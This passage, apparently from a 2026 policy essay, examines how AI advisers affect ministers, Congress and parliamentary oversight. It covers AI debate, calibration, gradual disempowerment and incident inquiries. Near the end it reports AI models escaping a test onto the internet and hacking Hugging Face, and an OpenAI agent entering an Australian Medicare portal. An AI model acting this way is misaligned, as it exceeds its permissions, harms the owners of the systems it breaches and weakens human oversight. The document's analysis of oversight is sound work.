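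A questionnaire of this kind is only a rough guide to what a model would advise about a flood wall. Lucau and Voicu think a model's ignorance of local circumstances is a greater danger to legislators than a consistent bias. But bias may matter more when the question is how to spend money. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Fisher and colleagues in which people who used a biased model shifted their decisions about public spending towards its bias, whatever their own politics and largely without noticing. A minister who consults a second system with the same bias is unlikely to notice the shift either.

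Consulting a second system can also lead a minister to give less weight to their own judgement. In an experiment described in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast about a municipal task, received numerical advice, and then forecast again. When the advice came from two AI systems, one belonging to their organisation and one personal, they gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight. If a minister did the same, and both systems overstated the cost of the wall by 30%, the minister would revise a correct first estimate to one about 20% too high.

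The researchers also had the organisation's system shift its own number to offset the personal system's error. This reduced but did not remove the average error in people's final forecasts. A department could adjust its figures for its minister in the same way if it knew what her chatbot was telling her. She would then receive a figure that nobody in the department thought correct, and that figure would mislead her on any day she didn't consult the chatbot.

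### Two systems before one judge

Some AI researchers hope to get more from a second system by having it argue with the first. In a debate, two systems, often copies of one model, defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so the judge need only follow the exchange. Weber expected something similar when a committee heard experts contradict each other. A round of rebuttal could also bring out more of the truth in the models of rival advisers.

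Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tried this with reading-comprehension questions. The debaters could read and quote the passage. The judges could not see it, but a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right answer out of two 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. AI judges weaker than the debaters were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, which is about chance. Trivial features of one side's argument easily misled some weak AI judges.

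Later results depend on the task and the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who also tested AI judges in 2024, found that debate beat answering directly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where both had the same material. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference between human and AI judges, which suggests that a minister should listen to the debate herself rather than leave the judging to a cheaper, weaker model.

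*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, which are closer to politics. The judges were members of the public, some with mainstream views and some sceptical of the scientific consensus. They heard either a debate or a single AI consultant that argued for an answer chosen at random. Judges were more accurate overall after a debate, and they switched less often from a true belief to a false one. The benefit was greatest for judges with mainstream views. Debate made sceptics less overconfident, but their beliefs changed in similar ways under both arrangements.

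A consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to improve on. But a minister who defers to an adviser that is right 90% of the time will be right more often than Khan's human judges were after a debate. Debate is more useful when she doesn't know how reliable her adviser is, or when someone may have given it a reason to mislead her.

Only some of the minister's problems resemble reading-comprehension questions. If she asks whether anyone reported a crack in the embankment, one side can quote the inspector's report and a program can confirm that the quotation is genuine. She can't check which curve is right by consulting a document, and two copies of a model debating it could share an assumption that neither would challenge. How much to spend on preventing a death is a question of values, with no answer to look up. Lucau and Voicu cite work by Bandaru and colleagues in which AI systems debating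 politics drifted towards left-leaning positions even after researchers had given them opposing identities. A minister who wants to hear both sides of a question about values may therefore not get them from a debate.

### Comparing advice with outcomes

Checking advice against results can expose a mistake that all sources and systems share. This works best with frequent, short-term forecasts. Suppose the system gives a range for the river's level each week, and the level should fall inside that range 90% of the time. After 50 weeks, about 45 of the levels should have done so. If only 35 did, the minister can see without knowing any hydrology that the ranges are too narrow.

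The 1% estimate is much harder to test. The chance of ten years without such a flood is 90% if the estimate is correct and 82% if the true figure is 2%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would, after ten years without such a flood, still put the chance that the 2% figure is correct at 47%. A good record on weekly river levels is some evidence that a system handles rivers well, but she can learn little from it about floods that the gauge has never recorded.

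A system's record can also go out of date while its name stays the same. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the newer version's share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. A minister who had tested and trusted the older version would have had no reason to expect the change.

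Somebody also has to keep a record of the advice. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his official prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, a magazine obtained seven of Peter Kyle's questions to ChatGPT through a freedom of information request, but the government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". If the minister wants to know in five years whether her AI adviser was right about the wall, she should save its answer now, along with her question and the model version.

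## AI analysts for legislators and the gap with the executive

A minister can connect an AI adviser to her department's files. A legislator who wants to question her can often use the same model, but without the files.

If AI improves a legislature's and the executive's understanding by the same amount, the gap between them does not change. Suppose a committee understands 20% of the files on a subject and the department's officials understand 90%. If AI raises both figures by five percentage points, the gap stays at 70 points. In the model of formal and real authority, the officials' view would prevail in 72% of cases without AI and 71% with it.

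But officials who already understand 90% have little left to learn. If AI raised the committee to 50% and the officials only to 95%, the officials' view would prevail in just under half of cases. Gains in staff time have no such ceiling. If AI saves everyone an hour a week, a subcommittee with five staff gains five hours and an agency with 500 specialists gains 500.

### Knowledge, files and hours

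AI should narrow the gap most in technical knowledge. An aide with a politics degree can ask a chatbot what a discount rate is, why economists disagree about it, and which figures in an agency's table depend on it. The agency's economists learn much less from the answers, because they have studied the subject for years.

AI may widen the gap in official information, because a ministry can let its own system search records, such as invoices, that exist only on its server and that a legislature's system cannot reach. AI does weaken the old tactic of overwhelming a committee with documents. An AI system can sort 40,000 pages in hours and point staff to the few hundred worth reading, although the ministry can still withhold the most important ones.

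AI's effect on staff time is the hardest to predict. It saves hours in every office, but the executive has far more offices than the legislature. It also makes text easier to produce, and someone in the legislature has to read the extra rules, memos and draft bills.

### Pricing sixteen ships

In a hypothetical case, a navy asks a committee for 16 patrol ships and says they will cost $6 billion. Shipyards get more efficient with practice, so analysts often assume that the cost of a ship falls by a fixed percentage each time the number built doubles. In its cost model, the navy puts the first ship at $500 million and assumes a 10% drop per doubling, so the second ship costs $450 million, the fourth $405 million and the eighth about $365 million.

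With AI, an aide can rebuild this model in an afternoon and start changing the assumptions, where the committee would otherwise need a cost analyst. If the cost falls by only 5% per doubling, the 16 ships cost almost $7 billion. The aide has found an assumption that changes the total by nearly $1 billion, but neither she nor the AI system can tell from the model which percentage is right.

She needs the contract data for that. If the yard has delivered four ships, the fourth should have cost $405 million under the navy's assumption and $451 million under the more pessimistic one. After allowing for inflation and design changes, she should be able to tell from the invoices which figure is closer. If she doesn't have the invoices, the navy can answer every question by saying that the yard's records support its figure.

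Suppose the committee can expose a bad estimate only if it obtains the data and analyses them correctly, and AI raises its chance of a correct analysis from 30% to 90%. If it has a 20% chance of obtaining the data, its overall chance rises from 6% to 18%. If it has an 80% chance, its overall chance rises from 24% to 72%. AI therefore makes Weber's right of inquiry more valuable. The same software would help an opposition more in the Bundestag, if it is large enough to use that right, than in the House of Commons.

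The navy can use AI to run a thousand more forecasts, but none of them will change what the fourth ship cost. A legislature can therefore get better at catching mistakes even if the gap with the executive stays the same.

### What legislators already do with AI

The House approved ChatGPT Plus for limited use in June 2023. Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes* (2024) quotes a senior House administrator who found language models useful for proofreading and first drafts of memos and summaries. In the Washington Examiner, Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, says staff also use chatbots to pick out the main points of witnesses' written testimony before a hearing. Members once wanted the same kind of help from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

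Some offices have built their own tools. Representative Keith Self's office built one that summarises newly introduced bills (Committee on House Administration, *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*). Zachary Florman, a Democratic communications director, built a bot that follows House floor action in real time (Roll Call, *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing*, 2026).

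In January 2026, the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, used a "Byrd Bot" to help prepare a proposal for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The bot sifts documents and generates text meant to comply with the Senate's Byrd rule, which requires every provision in a budget reconciliation bill to affect the budget. Knowing the rule is valuable because these bills need only a simple majority. Members normally get this technical knowledge from a few specialists.

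Comparing a bill with existing law is a more modest and safer use of AI. A bill may contain only an instruction to strike one word from a section and insert another, which a reader can't understand without the section. The House's Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change the existing text. If it can't place a change with confidence, it returns an error, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. A member then knows which passage to check herself. The minister got no such warning when her search for a cracked embankment found nothing.

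AI can also help Congress oversee regulations. CRS uses it to analyse the public's comments on proposed rules. This use is promising because most of the comments are public, so official secrecy is less of an obstacle. The work has also mattered more since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that the decision moved responsibility for complex regulation from agency specialists to congressional offices that were already overstretched.

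Legislators without staff probably have the most to gain from AI. Vermont's legislators have neither offices nor paid aides. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that state lawmakers use AI to transcribe hearings posted on YouTube, which lets them follow hundreds of bills across many committees. Lobbyists do the same, although they already had people to send to the hearings.

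Parliaments in other countries are experimenting with AI too. In testimony to House appropriators, Schuman (2026) cited a collection of use cases from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments. But measured results are scarcer, and the Romanian test of AI-written justifications was small. Most of the American examples are anecdotes from people who like the tools, and none involves a committee using AI to catch an agency's mistake.

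### Six models and a thousand bills

In June 2026, CRS director Karen Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that CRS had tested six language models on summaries of about 1,000 bills over two years. Less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. Legis1, a political news and data service, reports 3,000 summaries, so the models may have produced several for each bill.

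Reports of the hearing don't name the models, but some were probably old. CRS was already developing five models to summarise bills in March 2024 and hoped to use them soon, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). CRS plans to compare ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot over twelve months of fiscal 2027. Until it has done so, the 3% figure is weak evidence about current systems. It is still a reason for caution, because summarising documents is among the tasks people most readily trust AI to do.

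The figure may also make the summaries seem worse than they were, because each had to meet four standards at once. If a model met each standard 41% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than 3% of its summaries would meet all four. There is also no pass rate for analysts' own first drafts to compare the figure with.

A failed AI draft can still save time if it needs only a small correction. If an analyst discards every failed draft and starts again, she has to check every draft but avoids writing only the summaries whose drafts pass. With a 3% pass rate and summaries that take two hours to write, she avoids an average of 3.6 minutes of writing per summary, so AI saves time only if she can check a draft faster than that. If she corrects the failures instead, the pass rate hardly matters, so CRS should time the corrections in its next test.

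In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) complained that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) was holding AI to a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing". Her complaint is fair for drafts that an analyst will correct, but CRS needs the strict standard for what it publishes because members of Congress use its work to check everyone else's.

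Keeping to the standard leaves thousands of bills without a summary. CRS has 12 people summarising bills, and members had introduced more than 14,000 in the current Congress by the spring of 2026, according to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*. That is over 1,100 bills per person. Donfried proposed dividing the work into steps and giving AI the easier ones. The Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* quotes her example, a tool that would identify the bills heading for a vote so that analysts can start with those.

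### Bills with bugs in them

Lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into legal language. Congressional aides and outside groups now send them bills drafted with Claude or ChatGPT. The Next Web summarises an investigation by Owen Dahlkamp of Politico, who interviewed eight current and former officials with experience of the office. One person who had advised the office said its lawyers need longer to fix an AI-drafted bill than to write one from scratch.

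The mistakes are small, but they can change what a law does. A former head of the office said AI struggles to tell whether a sum should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Another person described bills that define "state" as the fifty states, which can shut Washington, DC, and tribal nations out of a federal programme. AI drafts also cite the wrong sections of existing law. A member who reads such a bill for its general sense will probably miss these mistakes.

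AI has not yet clearly caused a large increase in the office's work. Requests in the first 60 days of the current Congress were 72% higher than two years before, but over the first 13 months the rise was only 5.7%. Warren Burke, who runs the office, wrote in March 2026 that it was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". His lawyers may find the errors hard to catch, because 58% of them have served for less than ten years. Politico reported no case of either chamber voting on a bill written entirely by AI.

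AI's errors in drafting laws are only indirect evidence about how well it does analysis. If an aide uses AI to write a question for an admiral and the question is foolish, she loses a minute of the hearing, whereas a court may have to apply a law that contains an unnoticed AI mistake. A legislature could therefore reasonably forbid AI drafts and encourage AI research. But the same lawyers and analysts could end up spending their days correcting errors in that research.

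### Who may use which tools

As of September 2026, Senate staff could use three chat tools at no cost to their offices: Microsoft Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and ChatGPT Enterprise. The sergeant at arms, who oversees the Senate's cybersecurity, had not authorised any AI agents, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*. The rules forbid AI platforms from searching internal drives, shared folders or email on their own.

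In the case of the ships, a Senate aide with 3,000 pages of contracts couldn't give an agent the whole folder and ask it to find every clause that makes the navy pay for delays. She would have to choose which pages to put into a chat tool, if she were allowed to use one for them, and she might leave out the amendment that mattered.

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, says his office has an AI staffer called Albert that is great for research. He has complained that "crazy rules" stop him from connecting outside systems to the Senate's. Daniel Schuman, who directs the American Governance Institute, thinks the sergeant at arms has an incentive to slow most things down because that office will be blamed if something goes wrong. The officials Weber described had similar motives, but the sergeant at arms works for the legislature.

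The caution is also justified. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped onto the open internet during an internal test and hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent with access to a senator's email could expose the names of officials who had secretly reported wrongdoing, and after such a leak fewer people would be willing to talk to the senator's committee. The Senate could avoid most of that risk by giving an agent a copy of the ship contracts and no connection to email or the internet.

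The House allows more. It has approved tools from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for particular uses, but its staff don't always know what is allowed. One aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Claude runs his office's communications budget and had found him a contact for a television interview. He knew he shouldn't give it constituents' data, but said of the other rules, "I don't know all of them".

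Wilson testified that the House puts every product through the same security review, however low the risk, and that offices can wait more than a year for approval. By then the supplier may have replaced the model several times. She asked Congress for $500,000 to hire more reviewers and approve low-risk products faster.

### What the executive can get

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to submit their most advanced models to the government for review. The review is voluntary and can start up to 30 days before a company releases a model to its "trusted partners". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency were to help develop classified tests for the models.

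When an agency gets a month's early access to a model for security testing, the test results are more valuable than the access, which will not help it write a better budget. The results are official information about AI itself. If Congress wants to regulate a model's ability to break into computers, members will have to ask the agencies for their measurements of that ability.

Later in June the administration went further and put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users, so it withdrew both models everywhere. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. Lau and her co-authors do not list Congress among those given access. The department lifted the controls completely four days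 later, so the agencies had only a short head start. The NSA reportedly kept access to Claude Mythos under a separate waiver. At the White House's request, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations the White House had vetted.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model". Her objection matters even if Congress never needs the newest model. Members would not accept an executive that could suspend their staff for two weeks, but a House committee that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it in June because of a decision by the executive branch, which the committee might have been investigating.

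Money accounts for less of the gap than one might expect. The executive has a far larger budget than Congress, and Trump has ordered military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Wilson points out that the agencies supporting Congress lack the innovation offices and shared AI programmes of their executive counterparts. But the sums requested for them are small. Wilson's three requests total $2.15 million, and the Library of Congress wants $5.4 million for a secure AI platform on which CRS could use confidential data. The larger sum is less than a thousandth of the price of the 16 ships.

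### Which way the gap moves

People who expect AI to help legislatures more than executives can argue that it adds less for officials, who already had the expertise. A committee's best hope was always to find the one weak assumption in a long document, and AI makes that search quick and easy. The opposition's staff have a motive to search but until now have mostly lacked the time and training. This argument is strongest where the facts are public, as with comments on regulations, or where the legislature has a strong right to demand them.

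The opposing argument is that executives own the data, employ more people who can use AI, and can partly decide which models anyone else may use. They can also use AI to produce more for a legislature to check. For example, the Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini would let it issue rules faster than a committee could study them. The argument is strongest for defence and intelligence, where the facts are secret and agencies have the best access to advanced models.

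In 2026 the second argument fits Washington better. Congressional staff have gained much technical knowledge, but the Senate does not let them use AI agents, and AI has given Congress no new access to official information. The tools will keep improving for both Congress and the executive, so the outcome depends mainly on whether committees can get an agency's data, have a secure place to analyse it, and employ someone who can tell when the AI's answer is wrong.

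Congress can arrange access to the data before it has a dispute with the navy. When it votes the money for the first ship, it could require the navy to send the committee each ship's costs in a spreadsheet within a month of delivery. Members of both parties would then have the figures for the fourth ship when the navy asked for more, without needing a majority to subpoena them.

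## Whether AI advisers deepen politicians' dependence

A committee that gets the navy's cost data may ask an AI adviser to analyse them, and will then depend on the adviser as well as the navy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and states in small steps like this, without any AI system seizing power. Elections and parliaments might survive, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is.

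Applied to politicians, the argument has four premises:

1. AI advice becomes better than anything politicians or their staff can produce.
2. Competition makes it costly to ignore.
3. Checking it takes knowledge that politicians and their staff no longer hold.
4. Those who shape the systems therefore shape the decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from history and economic reasoning. They don't measure how politicians use advice, and each of their premises can be disputed.

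### Better, compulsory, uncheckable and steered?

An adviser can be better on average but worse in unusual cases, as the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Statistical models, including language models, do well in common situations partly by doing worse in rare ones, and may give no sign that a situation is rare. Suppose an AI adviser gets 95% of ordinary questions right and 50% of unusual ones, while a minister's staff get 85% of both. If one question in ten is unusual, the AI adviser is right 90.5% of the time, more often than the staff. A minister who always followed it would still be more likely to get a wrong answer about a flood unlike any on record. People struggle with unusual cases too, so the real gap in those cases may be smaller.

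Some questions have no best answer. One of Farrell and Shalizi's examples is the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that had to choose between reviving the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. An AI system can propose a balance between the two, but no test can show that the balance is right. The first premise is therefore much stronger when applied to technical knowledge than to the choice of goals.

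The second premise is strongest in defence, where a country that refuses to use AI may fall behind its rivals. It is weaker for a minister in charge of flood walls, because a government can make poor decisions about floods and still win the next election on its tax policy, whereas a firm that keeps making worse decisions than its competitors may go bankrupt. Opposition parties also gain from finding mistakes in the government's AI advice, so both sides have a reason to check it.

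*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, adds that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. But an interruption, even one much longer than Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026, would probably only delay the pressure to use AI.

The third premise is wrong about politicians, who never had most of this knowledge. Their officials and staff had it, and could lose it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon replace. Suppose a department has 20 hydrologists and 10% of them leave each year. If it stops hiring because an AI adviser answers most of its questions, it will have about seven left after ten years. If it replaces half of those who leave, it will have about twelve. The minister may not notice the difference, because answers will keep arriving. But the government controls hiring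 and can decide to keep the hydrologists.

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that anyone can steer these systems precisely, because little is known about how a model compresses the text it learns from. Their "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy using language models will be harder to control than critics fear or supporters hope. Cruder steering is possible, however. Chinese developers train models to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, with uneven success, and a supplier can quickly change a model's hidden instructions. An AI adviser can also shape a decision without anyone intending it. If it regularly leaves out cheaper walls, the minister will build an expensive one.

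The third premise matters most. A politician can tolerate an adviser who knows more than she does, and even one she can't risk ignoring, as long as somebody else can tell when the advice is wrong.

### What officials lose and what they keep

On the opposing view, AI advisers make politicians less dependent on their officials. Weber's official was powerful partly because nobody else could read the file for the minister. An AI adviser can cheaply give her a second opinion. She can ask it as many questions as she likes, including basic ones that might make her look foolish in front of her department. An official who expects her to do this has a reason to summarize the file more carefully.

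Farrell and Shalizi's account of AI supports part of this argument. They call AI a social technology, meaning a way of organising relations between people, like a market or a bureaucracy. A minister who consults a language model is drawing on a compressed version of what other people have written. Such systems can also combine information that a government already holds in different places. For example, papers in a Nebraska field office may become valuable only when someone combines them with figures from Florida and national data held near Washington.

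Language models may also make it easier for officials to check each other, because they are good at translating between jargons. The American armed services use such different terms that the Defense Department has a programme to standardise them. If the air force proposes an expensive vanity project, the navy has aircraft of its own and good reason to warn its friends in Congress. Easier translation could make that warning better informed, though Farrell and Shalizi don't predict how it will affect such rivalries.

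All these technologies work by summarising, and a summary can favour whoever knows how to exploit it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners mixed just enough good grain into a poor batch to lift it into a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated, but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system was rigged against them. People who lose out because of an AI summary may have the same trouble.

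Officials can exploit summaries too. Chinese leaders judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, so the officials learned to manipulate the growth figures. If leaders start to rely on AI-written assessments, Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to slant the documents that the AI reads. Under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on their reports, and more than 30 million people starved. AI advisers let leaders examine files that only officials used to read, but officials still write those files. A leader could have questioned an AI adviser at length about the harvest reports and still believed them.

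### Three advisers from one company

Suppose the environment minister, the official who wrote the flood plan and the opposition's spokesman all use AI systems from the same company. Each asks their system whether the engineers fitted the right curve to the gauge readings, and each system answers yes. The minister tells Parliament that even her opponents' analysis supports the plan.

If a politician puts the same question to three AI systems, their agreement may give her no more reason to trust the answer than she would have from one system alone. If each system gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and all three make the same mistakes, the answer they agree on is still wrong 10% of the time.

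Suppose she also asks a hydrologist who is right only 80% of the time but works from the raw readings and makes unrelated mistakes. If he agrees, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 10% to about 3%. This less accurate but independent adviser helps her more than two more copies of the better one would.

The systems' answers might also conflict. The official would probably ask whether the plan is sound, while the spokesman would ask for its worst flaw. Farrell and Shalizi warn that these systems can give very different answers depending on who asks and how. Parliament could then hear an argument that came mostly from the wording of the questions, while nobody mentioned a mistake that all three systems had made.

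Advice based on different files would be somewhat more independent. If the spokesman has readings from the town council, his system may catch an error in the department's figures, though not one in its own statistical reasoning. A system from another company would help to the extent that it makes different errors. The minister and Parliament can take this into account only if they know where the advice came from, so every AI-assisted briefing should name the model and version used.

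These systems serve users on opposing sides, unlike the deregulation tool that Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders called an agent of partisans, but each system has tendencies that come from its supplier. The minister now depends less on her official, but all three of them depend more on the company.

### The company as the new expert

This transfer of politicians' dependence from officials to companies is the most likely of the three outcomes. Weber's entrepreneur knew his own business better than any ministry did, and an AI company has the same advantage over the state. When the subject is AI itself, the minister's permanent officials are often dilettantes too.

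Congress already gets much of its knowledge of AI from the industry. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him saying their boss "wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. Company briefings supply the missing knowledge. Hammond says Nvidia has plenty of chip experts, but its view of the rules on chip sales reflects its financial interests.

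In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta spent $26 million. Their combined $48.5 million is slightly more than the Office of Technology Assessment's last budget, adjusted for inflation, although Google and Meta also lobby on many subjects besides AI.

The Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress place technologists in congressional offices, and Hammond's think tank trains staff and helps run trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics say the fellowships too often have links to the industry. Kevin Kosar thinks they do good overall, but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for people it could hire itself. A fellow who understands the technology can help a member see through a company's claims, but the member should know who pays the fellow and where the fellow hopes to work next.

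Parties and governments outside Congress's own offices do the same. House Democrats created a commission to develop AI expertise "in partnership with the innovation community" (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission*, 2025). Advocacy groups complained that its leaders had deep ties to Big Tech (Axios, *Inside Democrats' AI division*, 2026). In Australia, the industry department released emails in which OpenAI shared draft plans for a launch event and invited the department's suggestions (DISR, 2026). OpenAI's technical staff later helped 60 public servants build prototypes with its products (Tarre, *OpenAI runs AI workshop for public servants in Canberra*, 2026). Officials therefore learn what the tools can do partly from the people who sell them, though none of this proves that a company changed a policy.

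Competition between companies offers some protection, because a rival has the knowledge and the motive to expose a false claim. It offers less when the companies' interests coincide, just as a second expert adds little in the economists' models when both experts are biased in the same direction. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both told an Australian parliamentary committee that the country would need to change its copyright law to encourage investment in data centres and the training of AI models there.

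### Can economics say how much an adviser will take?

Aghion and Tirole's model belongs to principal-agent theory, which studies how one person (the principal) gets another (the agent) to act in the principal's interest. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked whether this theory can predict what happens when the agent is an AI system. They focused on "agency rents", the extra benefit that an agent gets because its principal can't monitor it perfectly.

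According to the theory, agents' rents tend to rise when tasks become more complex or harder to monitor, and competition between agents reduces them. AI could raise rents because its work may be difficult to monitor, but it could also lower them because AI is easy to copy, which could increase competition.

Carlier and Davidson found the existing models much less useful for predicting the size of the rents. They searched extensively and asked specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Results also change sharply with a model's assumptions. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, for example, the minister doesn't know which project is best, but he knows there are several. But if an AI adviser never mentions that engineers could have used another curve, the minister won't know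 to ask about it.

Economists can model such unawareness, but Carlier and Davidson thought the results would follow too directly from the assumptions to teach them much. The economist Robin Hanson replied that human principals are often unaware of things too, and that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions also follow directly from its assumptions. He is right that a simple model can be useful, but the minister can't find out whether the second curve exists from a model that assumes she has never heard of it.

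A related difficulty is that instructions are often incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare them to contracts, which usually leave some situations out. For example, a contract to deliver peas may not provide for rotten ones. A minister who asks for the cheapest wall that will hold back the 1% flood hasn't said whether the wall may send the water into the next village. An experienced official would probably raise the point, and an AI adviser might too, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that it will.

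Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too*, objected that Hanson's confidence depends on institutions or rivals that stop agents from abusing their power. People also betray their principals when they can get away with it. If Armstrong is right, it matters a great deal whether anyone can detect an abuse, which is partly what a parliament's right of inquiry is for.

### What a parliament should demand

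To apply Weber's right of inquiry to a decision that relied on an AI adviser, a committee would need records from the company as well as the department.

| Demand | Who holds it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of questions and answers | The department, and the company if it runs the system | Whether the minister heard of a doubt before she signed |
| Standing instructions, which the system receives before each question | The department for its own, the company for the rest | Whether anyone told the system to favour an option or avoid a subject |
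| Test results | The company and any government testers | How often the system fails on similar questions |
| Testimony under oath | The officials who chose the system and the engineers who tested it | Why they accepted a known fault, and what they never wrote down |

Companies will say these are trade secrets. Weber wanted to protect firms' technical processes, which would cover how a company trains its models. That protection is harder to extend to a list of the model's failures. The minister's logs are sensitive because they record her half-formed thoughts, so a small committee with a duty of confidentiality should read them.

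An Australian case shows how much a parliament can learn from testimony. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent under evaluation entered a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and accessed non-public statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The agent was not advising anyone, but the company alone had the facts, much as officials did in Weber's account.

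On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI and apologised. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). When members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He also said OpenAI had reported a more recent hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Public exposure had evidently made the company quicker to report breaches, as Weber would have expected.

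To test Kwon's account, the committee would need the June logs and the messages in which staff discussed whom to tell, and it would want to question the staff who wrote those messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, and a parliament has little power to compel a witness who stays abroad. An earlier Australian Senate committee had complained of AI companies' "disappointing avoidance" of its questions, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*.

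The opposition proposed the committee, and the government backed it in August (Hastie, Duniam and Violi 2026, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*). Under Weber's minority right, a large enough opposition would not have needed that backing.

Even with complete logs, a parliament that wanted to repeat OpenAI's or Anthropic's search for incidents would need AI to do it, possibly from the company under investigation. OpenAI is using its own models to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, a year's review would cost more than running the Congressional Research Service for a year. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government systems. Kulveit and colleagues had predicted that human review of AI might depend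 on more AI.

A random sample would find common faults. If an AI adviser left out a serious doubt in 1% of its answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such answer. A hydrologist would still have to recognise what was missing. The sample would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 answers. For rare incidents like the Medicare breach, a legal duty to report would work better than a search. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian committee that they would welcome such a duty.

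Congress has more power over these companies because they are American. Before the November 2026 elections, the law firm King & Spalding advised in *Where do we go from here* that a Democratic House could compel testimony and documents. Democrats then won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

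He was replying to someone who had suggested televised trials of technology executives. Such hearings might produce more apologies like Kwon's, but members would learn more from engineers' test records. Democrats also haven't settled who will do the work. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill on advanced AI to expand incident reporting and add some audits, which would give Congress information without a new subpoena each time.

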